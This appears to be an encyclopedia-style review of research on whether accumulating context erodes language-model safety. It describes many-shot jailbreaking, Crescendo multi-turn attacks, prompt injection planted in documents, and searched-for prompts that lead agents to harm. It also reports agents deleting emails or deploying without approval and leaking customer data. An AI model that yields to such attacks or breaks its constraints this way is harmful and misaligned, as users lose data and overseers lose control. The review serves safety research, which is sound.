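# Adversarial and Benign Context Accumulation in Claims of Alignment Collapse

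## What adversarial and benign context accumulation mean

Context accumulation is the build-up of text in a language model's input during a conversation or task. The input starts as instructions and a request. After an hour of work, it may also hold dozens of earlier messages, file contents, error reports and a lot of the model's own writing. Several recent papers connect this build-up with a loss of safe behaviour, in which a model grants a dangerous request it declined at the start of the conversation, or an agent breaks a rule after following it for an hour. Some of these papers call the loss "alignment collapse".

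The evidence comes from two different situations. In adversarial accumulation, someone creates or selects text to make the model break its safety rules. In benign accumulation, text builds up through ordinary use, and nobody is trying to make the model misbehave. A result from one situation may not hold in the other.

### The context window and the agent loop

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Everything in a request counts toward the window: standing instructions from the developer, every earlier message, documents and images, descriptions of the available tools, and the reply the model is writing. Anthropic's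 recent Claude models have a window of a million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. With each new message, the model receives the whole earlier conversation again, and its reply becomes part of the input for the next turn.

In a chat, the context grows at the speed of human typing. Agents fill the window much faster. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", where a tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a command line. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent opens the test and the source file, runs the test, gets a long error report, edits a line, then runs the test again and gets another report. The files and reports all enter the context, which already holds thousands of tokens though the user has typed only one sentence. In *A Survey on Agentic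 Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) split the loop into eight stages, from reading the request to reviewing the agent's own output, and note that an agent may repeat the middle ones (choose an action, carry it out, observe the result) many times within a single plan.

*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes such an agent controlling a robot arm. An episode runs to hundreds of steps. Every tool call adds its result to the context, and every observation adds an image. By the time the arm gets near an obstacle, the context holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the instruction to avoid that obstacle is close to the beginning.

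Long tasks outgrow even a large context window, and answers tend to get worse well before that point. The usual remedy is compaction, in which software replaces the older part of the context with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can write their own summarization prompt in case the default summary drops something a later turn needs. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and discards redundant tool outputs. A safety rule that has not come up for an hour does not clearly belong in either category. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, makes the same point about compression in general: tuning a method to keep what the task needs does not ensure that it keeps a rule that never comes up until the agent breaks it.

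### Trained behaviour and written constraints

How much it matters that a rule drops out of the context depends on where the safe behaviour came from. Some of it comes from training. Developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, until it declines to help build a bomb, and it then declines whether or not the prompt mentions bombs. Other safe behaviour depends on a sentence in the input, such as "do not deploy without approval". An instruction of that kind, which limits what an agent may do, is a constraint. (Anthropic uses a similar phrase for something else: in presenting its constitution for Claude, Anthropic gives the name "hard constraints" to a few high-stakes behaviours in which the model should never engage, whatever the prompt.)

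OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, makes a related distinction between hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and defaults, which they can. It also says that training cannot cover every situation that arises in real use, so a trained refusal is a strong tendency rather than a guarantee.

The two sources of safety overlap, since a model obeys a written constraint only because training has inclined it to follow instructions. But the content of the constraint exists only in the text. An agent that loses the sentence "send no email outside the company" cannot otherwise know that such emails are forbidden, because they are normal at most companies. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found that under compaction, violations of company rules like this one rose far more than violations of norms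 that training also backs, such as keeping a customer's social security number private.

### What "alignment collapse" is supposed to claim

Alignment is the fit between what a model does and what its developers and users want from it, including safety. The weaker part of the collapse claim is erosion, meaning that the chance of an unsafe action at any given step rises as the context grows. The stronger part is that this rise becomes large or abrupt, so that trained or instructed safety behaviour largely stops holding. The fact that long tasks contain more failures does not establish either part. An agent with a constant failure rate of one in a hundred per step will more likely than not fail at least once in a hundred steps.

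Several papers make the bold version of the claim. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), about closed communities of agents that talk mainly to each other, describes safety constraints as "progressively diluted by the expanding context" until the safety boundary collapses. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) calls alignment a consumable resource that decays in operation. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports rapid collapse and abrupt transitions in structured dialogues designed to probe how a model shifts from refusing to complying.

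These papers propose different causes of collapse, though. Dilution concerns the amount of text. The structured dialogues work through the text's content, particularly the role it assigns to the model. *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) defines pressure as the work an agent still needs to do to get past the obstacles in its way, divided by its remaining capacity, and argues that safety breaks down above a threshold. An agent could reach that threshold in a short context if it could achieve its goal only by taking a forbidden action.

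Research on topics other than context uses "alignment collapse" in other senses. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) is about fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, which can weaken refusals even when the new training data are harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses the phrase in the same way. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the damage persists in every later conversation, whereas accumulated context leaves the weights unchanged. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) relies on this distinction and examines how context can sustain unsafe behaviour in a model whose weights stay fixed. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026), alignment collapse means that models agree with the user and fail to refuse when they should, in languages that their tokenizers split into many small tokens.

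The oddest use comes from Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* They gave competition mathematics problems to Qwen3 models, once in clean form and once with irrelevant text or a nested scenario around the problem, and varied how long the models could reason before answering. Their "alignment loss rate" is the proportion of its clean accuracy that a model loses on the altered problems:

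(clean accuracy − altered accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy

For Qwen3-14B with nested scenarios, the rate climbed from 9.2% without reasoning to 33.1% with up to 4,096 tokens of it. Over the same range, the model's accuracy on the altered problems rose from 28.75% to 32.91%, while its accuracy on the clean problems rose more, from 31.66% to 49.16%. That is hard to interpret as a collapse of alignment. Wu and colleagues argue that the reasoning text draws the model's attention away from the question, but this connects the mathematics result only weakly to context length, and earlier turns, tool results and files play no part in that result. In their refusal tests, refusals of plain harmful requests stayed above 99% with reasoning switched on, and the large drops came when the researchers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals.

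### Three questions inside "adversarial or benign"

"Adversarial or benign" sounds like a switch with two positions. It actually runs together three questions, and a single study can come out differently on each:

- Who asks for the harm: a user, a third party, or nobody?
- Who supplied the accumulated text: an attacker, an experimenter, or ordinary work?
- How did anyone come to pick this case: by sampling from real use, or by searching for failures?

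Five invented cases show how the answers come apart.

In a slow build-up, a user chats with a model about industrial chemistry, moves on to factory accidents, then to one accident in detail, and in the fifteenth message asks for instructions that the model would have refused to give in the first.

*The padded request.* A researcher takes a request that models normally refuse, surrounds it with 100,000 tokens of encyclopedia articles, and counts the refusals.

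An office agent is reading a supplier's documents for its user. A stranger has hidden an instruction in one of them for the agent to forward the user's inbox.

A coding agent has instructions not to deploy anything without approval. Three hours and several hundred tool calls later, it has lost track of the rule and deploys a fix without approval.

To search for a prompt, a program takes an everyday request to tidy a folder and rewrites it in hundreds of harmless ways. It runs an agent on each version and keeps the one after which the agent deleted the user's backups.

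| Case | Who asks for the harm | Who supplied the text | How the case came to be picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow build-up | The user | The user as attacker, plus the model's own replies | The user steers toward a failure |
| Padded request | An experimenter in the role of a user | The experimenter | By design, with the same request at each length |
| Planted line | A third party | Ordinary work, plus one line from an attacker | The attacker writes the line to cause a failure |
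| Lost approval rule | Nobody | Ordinary work | It came up in use |
| Searched-for prompt | Nobody | A search program, in harmless words | By searching for failures |

The slow build-up and the planted line are both attacks by any definition, but they reach the model by different routes. Security researchers describe such differences in a threat model, a statement of who the adversary is, what they want and what they can access. Shahriar and colleagues note that an adversary may be able to write to an agent's memory, publish a page the agent will retrieve, or control a tool it calls. None of these requires a conversation with the model, and nearly all of the surrounding context can come from honest work.

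Some users ask for harmful guidance without trying to attack the model. *TAF-MED* (2026) studied conversations in which a user says they intend to treat themselves and keeps asking for medical guidance that the model should withhold. These users apply pressure, but perhaps as a worried patient would. Of 2,915 conversations that were safe at the first turn, 1,789 later became unsafe. All but 224 of these failures came at the first follow-up, when the context was still too short for its length to be the cause.

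The padded request is harder to classify as adversarial or benign because its filler is harmless text that an experimenter adds for length. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) used between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, placed before or after the task description. Some of the padding was random, some was relevant to the task, and some was not. Since nobody wrote it to persuade the model, a change in refusals is some evidence of the effects of length and position, but much weaker evidence about a working session in which no harmful request arrives.

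*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a benign setting for cases where an agent loses track of an approval rule. The user means well, nothing in the dialogue or tool outputs contains hostile instructions, the user's authority has not changed, the original constraint still applies, and no attacker caused the context to grow. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get explicit approval before deleting any email. The agent complies at first. After some unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume without repeating the rule, and it starts deleting emails without approval.

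That definition specifies who asks for the harm and who supplied the text, but not how the cases were selected. Shen and colleagues built their scenarios to look for this failure, as experimenters generally do. Incidents from real deployments are also a selected sample, because people report the deployments that went wrong.

The agent may also stop following a rule that is still in its context, or compaction may have removed the rule. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports the first of these for prohibitions in a long debugging session. The description "nobody asks for the harm" can also need qualification. In Chen's opening example, a user asks the agent to email a contract to an outside lawyer, a reasonable request that happens to violate company policy.

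The labels "adversarial" and "benign" fail most clearly for prompts found by search. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of this general kind on agents that operate a computer, and describes the resulting harms as arising "without adversarial manipulation". That description fits the prompts' wording but not their selection, because a program went through variations looking for ones that end badly. Such a search can prove that a harmless sentence can set off a harmful action, but its success rate doesn't measure how often ordinary users will type such a sentence.

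### Four outcomes that are often pooled

Studies also differ in what they count as a failure. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* argues that a robot's safety rule should not depend on the prompt alone. In support, it lists poorer recall from the middle of long inputs, worse instruction following, drift from the system prompt, declining performance over many turns, and weaker trained safety behavior. These may all be real, but they are different failures, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

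The first outcome is failing to refuse, which means the model gives harmful help when someone asks for it. Researchers measure this by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, or by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour. The second outcome is breaking a constraint, where the action may be harmless apart from the rule against it. Shen and colleagues distinguish safety constraints from ordinary task requirements by the consequences of violating them. An agent that misses a requirement leaves a job unfinished and can usually try again, but an agent that breaks a safety constraint may do something irreversible, such as permanently deleting emails.

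The third, goal drift, is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. It need not involve any forbidden act. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) counts a drifting agent as misaligned in its behaviour even if its underlying values are correct. That is a defensible use of "misaligned", but such an agent is very different from a model that hands out weapon instructions.

Other reported failures are simply losses of competence. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a study of how models cope with many simultaneous instructions, found that GPT-4o mini lost the structure of its answer in 995 of 2,958 requests, by skipping or merging lines or by stopping early. The study calls this a "collapse of the answer", but it has nothing to do with safety. *COVENANT* (2026) uses "alignment" for the correct execution of a written workflow, and reports that it falls from 80% to 25% as the number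 of successive branch points rises from 2 to 10. In one example, an agent looks up a location that the user has already supplied. Calling this kind of mistake misalignment makes the word nearly useless for safety.

Incompetence can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is. An agent may look safe because it is too confused to carry out a harmful task, so *When Refusals Fail* examines whether agents with long inputs are resisting unsafe requests or are just less capable. An agent can also look dangerous because it clicked Delete when it meant to click Save. Jones and colleagues exclude such mistakes by checking the agent's written reasoning for a deliberate step toward the harm, but they admit that this reasoning is an imperfect guide to what drove the action.

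Shen and colleagues handle the problem with matched runs. They count a failure only if the agent completes the task safely when the current request restates the constraint, and completes the same task unsafely when the constraint appears only in the earlier history. An agent that cannot do the task at all drops out of the count. (A model that breaks the rule at random would still produce some of these pairs, so the design needs a short-history comparison as well.)

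### Counting attacks, and the problem of transfer

Two questions remain about alignment collapse. The first is how much of the evidence for it comes from attacks. The second is transfer, or how well results obtained under attack predict behaviour in ordinary use. The answer to the first depends on how prompts are classified. A prompt found by search is benign if classified by who asks for the harm, but adversarial if classified by how it was found.

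Whether findings from attacks transfer to ordinary work is a harder problem, and there are decent reasons to expect it and to doubt it. In Chen's compaction tests, summaries dropped rules both with and without an attacker, and the loss left the agent in the same position either way. But attackers choose text for its effect on the model, so a model that fails at the end of a carefully steered conversation may go through months of ordinary work without encountering anything like it. An attack could therefore correctly show how a safeguard fails and still be a poor guide to how often it fails in ordinary work.

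## Theory: what a long context can do and what it usually does

One mathematical framework covers both attacks and ordinary work. It treats the context as evidence about what kind of document the model is writing, and the model's behaviour shifts with that evidence. Attacks and ordinary work differ in what the evidence supports and how strongly.

### A proof that a bad prompt exists

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved the central formal result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). Under certain assumptions, if a model has any remaining tendency to misbehave, some prompt will bring the misbehaviour out.

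They start by scoring sentences. On a given behaviour, such as politeness, every sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and a model's behaviour after a prompt is the expected score of the next sentence it writes. They then split the model's probability distribution over text, P, into an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt arrives, and safety training makes it small. Since one can split any distribution this way, the equation alone assumes very little. The real assumptions concern the parts:

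- α is greater than zero, so training has weakened the bad behaviour without removing it.
- After every prompt, the ill-behaved component has an expected score no higher than some negative number γ.
- The two components stay distinguishable. If P₋ writes a text sentence by sentence, each new sentence raises the logarithm of P₋(text)/P₊(text) by more than β on average, however long the text already is.

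Under these conditions, for any tolerance ε there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model's expected score falls below γ + ε.

To prove this, Wolf and colleagues build the prompt by sampling sentences from P₋. After n sentences, the log ratio is above nβ on average. At least one sequence must do as well as the average, so some prompt has a ratio greater than e^(nβ). Bayes' rule then gives the odds of the ill-behaved component against the well-behaved one, once the model has read the prompt:

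new odds = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

The first factor is fixed and the second grows exponentially with length, so a long enough prompt overcomes any α above zero. Beyond that length, the model writes almost exactly what P₋ would. The remaining terms in the formula give the extra length needed to bring the remaining difference under ε.

Because α sits inside a logarithm, an attacker needs only 6.9/β more sentences if the model is made a thousand times less inclined to misbehave. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on the LLaMA family that β could be between 5 and 20, which means one or two more sentences at most. They also estimated that about three sentences would make the chat model Llama 2 13B misbehave, and it did start to misbehave at around that length. These estimates are rough because nobody can extract the "components" of a real model, so the researchers fine-tuned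 a second copy to misbehave and used it as a stand-in for P₋.

They also found that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before safety training. They therefore conjecture that safety training may lower α while making bad behaviour easier to single out with a prompt.

So the theorem is not really about long contexts. The prompt needs only three sentences because each one strongly shifts the model in the same direction.

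### Why existence says little about frequency

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. Trillions of them could be dangerous without anyone ever typing one by accident.

Beyond proving that a misaligning prompt exists, Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from P₋ will misalign the model. This requires one more assumption, which limits how much the log ratio varies. Prompts sampled from P₋ are text that an already misbehaving model would write, so the result does not cover a folder of invoices and test reports, which comes from a different distribution.

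For text of any other origin, the average push per sentence on the log odds works out as

(distance from that text to P₊) − (distance from that text to P₋)

where distance means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts text drawn from another. If ordinary text looks more like the output of the well-behaved component, the push is negative, and a longer context makes the model safer.

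Two of the paper's other theorems include a push of this kind. When a model refuses early in a conversation, the refusal becomes part of the context and makes the next refusal more likely, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh the model's own replies. A system prompt that encourages good behavior has a similar effect, and the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. In the Llama 2 experiment, the default system prompt delayed the attack by about one sentence.

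### In-context learning as updating

The same arithmetic appears in research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie (2021) traced this ability to the coherence of training documents. To predict the next word of a recipe or a legal brief, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Examples in a prompt serve as evidence for that inference, and the model continues the text to match.

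Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this into a curve that one can fit to data. Suppose a model has two modes of behaviour, with prior weights ρ₁ and ρ₂, and that they give a certain kind of example the probabilities p₁ and p₂. After n such examples, the odds between the modes are

(ρ₁/ρ₂) × (p₁/p₂)^n

Training can change the first factor, the second, or both. Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the prior weight of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples of that behaviour in the prompt still brought it back. (This is the principle of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the prompt with invented examples of a model complying.)

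It is unclear whether models really are Bayesian. Across seven Gemma and Llama models, the Bayesian curve had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a plain logistic curve with no theory of inference behind it. The researchers therefore don't claim to have proven that language models are Bayesian learners. In small models trained on artificial data, however, their Bayesian law extrapolated best from the first 5% of the examples to the rest. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) further supports the approach, reporting a correlation of 0.97 between the predicted and observed amounts of context at which a persona takes over.

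As an invented example of how this could work in a long session, suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 for an unsafe mode, and each item of context (a message, a file, a tool result) multiplies those odds by some factor. If the factor is 1.1, the odds are even after about 145 items. If it is 1.001, that takes about 13,800 items. At 500 tokens an item, the first case needs roughly 72,000 tokens, which fits in a current context window. The second needs nearly seven million, which is too many to fit, and compaction would have rewritten most of the context long before then.

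If the factors average 1 whatever came before, the odds practically never become even. Their expected value stays at its starting point, and the chance that they ever rise a millionfold is at most one in a million. Text written by the safe mode meets this condition, and it usually lowers the odds.

If each item multiplies the odds of the unsafe mode by 1.1, that mode has about 1% of the weight after 97 items and about 99% after 193. A plot of refusals would appear to drop abruptly between those points, even though every item changes the odds by the same factor. Such a drop is therefore poor evidence that a model has a distinct breaking point.

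This picture simplifies real text, where the tenth repetition of a point carries less evidence than the first and a single item may push much harder than a thousand others. It also leaves out some failures, such as an agent that breaks an approval rule because a summary dropped it. But for failures that do work by shifting the model between modes, the transfer question becomes the fairly concrete question of which way ordinary text pushes the model, and how hard. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues measured this. Their unsafe prompts consist of text chosen to push toward the unsafe behaviour.

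### More failures without more risk per step

Long tasks can produce more failures even if the context pushes nowhere at all. The per-step failure rate is the probability that a given step is unsafe, given that no earlier step was. If that rate is a constant p, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though the agent's thousandth step is no riskier than its first. This effect is exposure, which differs from erosion, where p itself would rise during the run.

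Raw counts can also mislead in the other direction. If 1,000 such agents attempt the same long task, about 95 will fail during the first hundred steps. Only around 406 will reach step 900 without failing, so the last hundred steps add about 39 first failures. The count falls by more than half even though the failure rate is unchanged. Testing for erosion therefore requires dividing the first failures in each stage by the number of runs that had not failed before it.

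Even dividing failures by the number of steps is not enough if some steps carry more risk than others. An office agent usually reads the files first and sends the email last, so its opportunities to leak something come late in the task. Its measured risk would rise with context length even if length had no effect. A fair test gives the agent the same decision after a short history and after a long one.

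### SafetyDrift: certain violation, given enough time

One of the more alarming claims about agents is best understood in terms of exposure. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) report in *SAFETYDRIFT* that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised. Their setting has no attacker. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent looks up records, reads customer emails, saves a working file, and sends a message that includes raw customer data. Each step looks reasonable, but the sequence leaks customer data.

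Dhodapkar and Pishori model an agent's risk by tracking the most sensitive data it has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. The first two can only go up. Twelve rules convert each combination into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The levels form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning an agent can enter it but never leave, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

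They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, for 357 runs of 2 to 25 steps, and estimated the probabilities from 285 of those runs:

| Current level | Stays | Moves to a higher level short of violation | Moves to violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 46% | none observed |
| Mild | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| Elevated | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 93% | no such level | 7% |

An agent in this chain reaches "violated" with probability 1, almost entirely because of how the chain is designed. "Violated" is the only state an agent cannot leave, and it can be reached from every other state, so a finite chain like this is certain to end there. Changing the 7% in the last row to one in a billion would only delay this. The chain also has no state for finishing the job, which is how real runs usually end. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the result applies to agents operating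 indefinitely, and that the useful figure is the risk within a task's expected length.

The data do supply the speed. From the table, an agent that starts out safe would take about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, whereas the actual runs averaged 8.3 steps. In those runs, 186 of 357 ended in a violation and 171 did not. The split by type of task is extreme:

| Type of task | Runs | Violations |
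|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

The 100% in the first row is somewhat suspect because the labels depend on which tools and files an agent used, not on what it wrote. An agent that reads sensitive customer records and then emails a properly anonymized summary can therefore count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori say this may inflate the rate for communication tasks.

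Task type also accounts for much of the paper's practical result. The paper's monitor, which looks up the risk for the agent's current level and task type, caught 94.7% of the violations in 72 test runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the clean runs. A much cruder rule that flags every communication and data-handling task before it begins would have caught 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) over the full set of runs and wrongly flagged 20 of 171 clean runs (11.7%). The monitor may still help an operator choose when to step in, but these figures don't show that tracking the agent's level adds much to knowing the task type.

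The chain cannot show whether an agent's caution erodes, because it uses the same probabilities at every step. Risk rises when an agent moves from "safe" to "mild" because an agent that holds sensitive data is closer to leaking it. This increase comes from accumulated access, and the agent could be as careful as it was at the start. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the current level matters, so the history has some influence, but the researchers did not test whether context length was the reason.

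### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) make the opposite claim about long interactions in *Drift No More?* They dispute what they call the prevailing intuition, that a model departs further and further from its instructions because of limited memory, lost information and compounding errors. The idea that alignment is a resource that a long task uses up is closely related to that intuition.

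Their measure compares a test model with GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference. Both receive the same conversation, and D_t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities for the reply at turn t. It is zero if the two models agree completely. The proposed dynamics are

D_(t+1) = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

where g_t is the systematic change, η_t is random noise no larger than ε, and δ_t is the effect of any reminder of the goal. The equilibrium D* is the level at which the expected change is zero. From this they derive a bound:

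|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

Here δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders, and λ lies between 0 and 1. The starting gap shrinks to λ times its previous size each turn, and the noise moves the divergence around within a band around D*.

Everything depends on λ being less than 1, which amounts to assuming that a model that has drifted a long way tends to come back. Unbounded drift fits the same recurrence if g_t stays positive at every level. The equation cannot decide between the two accounts, any more than the Markov chain could reveal whether agents get worse. (The bound also breaks down for strong reminders: when δ̄ exceeds ε, the right-hand side eventually turns negative, which is impossible for an absolute value. Dongre and colleagues describe the result as illustrative.)

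The argument therefore depends on two experiments. In the first, models rewrote a passage over eight turns in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit, while the user asked for more and more conflicting changes, such as a conversational style and a personal anecdote. In the second, models played customers of a shop or an airline in τ-bench, a set of simulated service conversations. In both experiments, divergence fluctuated from turn to turn but did not keep rising.

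Reminders at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% for the three models tested. Scores from a separate judge model rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 on a five-point scale.

The evidence for a force that pulls models back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues plotted each turn's change in divergence against its current level and took the downward slope as a sign of such a force. The slopes for the two Llama models without reminders were −1.05 and −1.43. But random noise around a fixed level also gives a slope of −1, because an unusually high turn tends to be followed by a lower one. Reminders reduced the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model, but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one, the opposite of the intended effect.

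The paper still supports a modest finding that drift did not build up over a short conversation and that restating the goal usually helped. Eight turns can't rule out slow growth, since a factor of 1.001 per item, as in the example above, changes the odds by only 1% over ten items. Agreement with GPT-4.1 about bullet points is also very different from safety, and the paper lists safety-critical settings as future work.

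Still, the study is useful evidence against the assumption that decline must continue, and it is compatible with *SafetyDrift*. Dongre and colleagues measure how far a model is from its reference at each moment, which can rise or fall, while Dhodapkar and Pishori count irreversible events, so their total can never fall. An agent's failure rate could rise a little and then settle at 0.1% per step, and over a thousand steps the agent would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

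### When an attack result should transfer

The failure rate in ordinary use is a sum over all the kinds of context that can arise. Each kind contributes

(how often ordinary use reaches it) × (how often the model fails there)

An attack study estimates how often a model fails in contexts chosen because they make failure likely. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary sessions reach such contexts. If an attack succeeds 80% of the time and one ordinary session in ten reaches a context that affects the model in the same way, that context alone produces failures in 8% of sessions. If only one session in 10,000 reaches it, the rate is 8 in 100,000. A company that runs a million sessions a day would still see about 80 failures daily, so a rare context can matter, but failures at that rate hardly support a claim that alignment collapses in normal use.

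Transfer therefore has two conditions, one of which is that the same mechanism operates in both settings. Invented examples of compliance shift a model toward complying, but a long debugging session contains no such examples unless the agent has been cutting corners and can read its own record of doing so. The loss of rules in compaction is a better candidate for a shared mechanism, since Chen observed it both with and without an attacker. One way to check is to remove the suspected cause, for instance by restoring a lost rule, and see whether the failures stop in both settings.

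The other condition is that ordinary use has an appreciable chance of reaching such contexts. How ordinary a context looks is a poor guide to this, since a harmless-looking prompt found by search may change a model's behavior much more than an ugly but routine error log. To test the condition, researchers would have to sample real sessions and measure how the model responds at different points in them.

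Results from failed attacks may carry over to ordinary contexts better than results from successful ones. If a strong attack fails to change a model's behavior, ordinary text that acts more weakly through the same mechanism probably won't change it either. This inference is only as reliable as the attack is strong, and it doesn't cover failures that need no push toward harm, such as forgetting a rule.

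## Experiments in which someone asks for harm

Some experiments place a harmful request late in a long context to test whether the model still refuses it. They differ mainly in what comes before the request: text that an attacker wrote to persuade the model to comply, harmless padding, or the record of an agent's own earlier steps.

### Many-shot jailbreaking and its power law

In *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with hundreds of examples of a model behaving badly and found that the attack's effectiveness followed a power law in the number of examples. The preprint plots results for Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, all now several generations old.

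Their main measure is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which falls as a harmful reply becomes more probable. The power law has the form

NLL = C × n^(−α)

where n is the number of examples, C is the level with a single example, and α determines how fast the curve falls. Suppose that α is 0.5, an invented value, and that the NLL is 4 after 16 examples. The harmful reply then has a probability of about 2%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves the NLL, so the probability is about 14% after 64 examples and 37% after 256.

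Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, reports the same kind of curve for harmless tasks, which models do better when the prompt contains more examples. The preprint adds that the attack tends to work better on larger models. Both findings suggest that the attack exploits ordinary in-context learning, an ability developers want their models to have. But n in the power law is the number of examples of bad behaviour, so the power law doesn't apply to an ordinary session that contains none.

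Schaeffer, a co-author, writes that fine-tuning against the attack only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. The scaling law still held, with a higher C and the same α. Modifying the prompt worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but came to a different conclusion about training. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and attacks followed by an appropriate reply. This reduced the slope itself, to zero on some datasets. With 48 examples in the prompt, the original model was highly susceptible, while the attack almost never worked on the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model was also less likely to refuse harmless requests that look suspicious.

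Ackerman and Panickssery project that on one dataset their fine-tuned model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They treat this length as unreachable because they give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projected failure point is well inside the window.

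*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that a simpler defence, appending one fixed example of safe behaviour, substantially lowers the attack's success on both open-weight and commercial models. This would be hard to explain if every example carried equal weight. The last item in the context may have more influence than earlier ones.

### Crescendo, and harmful answers that look harmless

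Russinovich and two colleagues described the Crescendo attack in 2024. The attacker starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's answers until it produces something it would have refused to produce if asked directly.

In a later study, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, automated the attack and ran it 20 times for each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded 64.2% of the time against Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against a version of the same model with "circuit breakers", a kind of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content, it succeeded 54.2% of the time. A range of single-message attacks had averaged only 3.8% against that hardened version. (An automated judge scored the Crescendo runs, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it did not always share their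 definition of success.)

They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. It was right more than 99% of the time on single exchanges it had not seen in training. They took five successful Crescendo conversations that they had conducted by hand, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it.

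The probe tended to class a smaller share of the answer as harmful when Bullwinkel and colleagues included more turns. In all but one of the conversations, most of that drop came with the first additional exchange. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't refuse because no single request is explicitly harmful. By the last turn, the context contains everything needed for the harmful answer, but the model still processes that answer as harmless.

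The researchers ran two further tests to find the cause. In one, they gave the model the whole conversation as a single message from the user. The probe's readings barely changed, so the effect did not depend on the earlier answers being marked as the model's own. In the other, they prevented the final answer from drawing on the model's earlier replies. This raised the harmful share in some conversations and made little difference in others.

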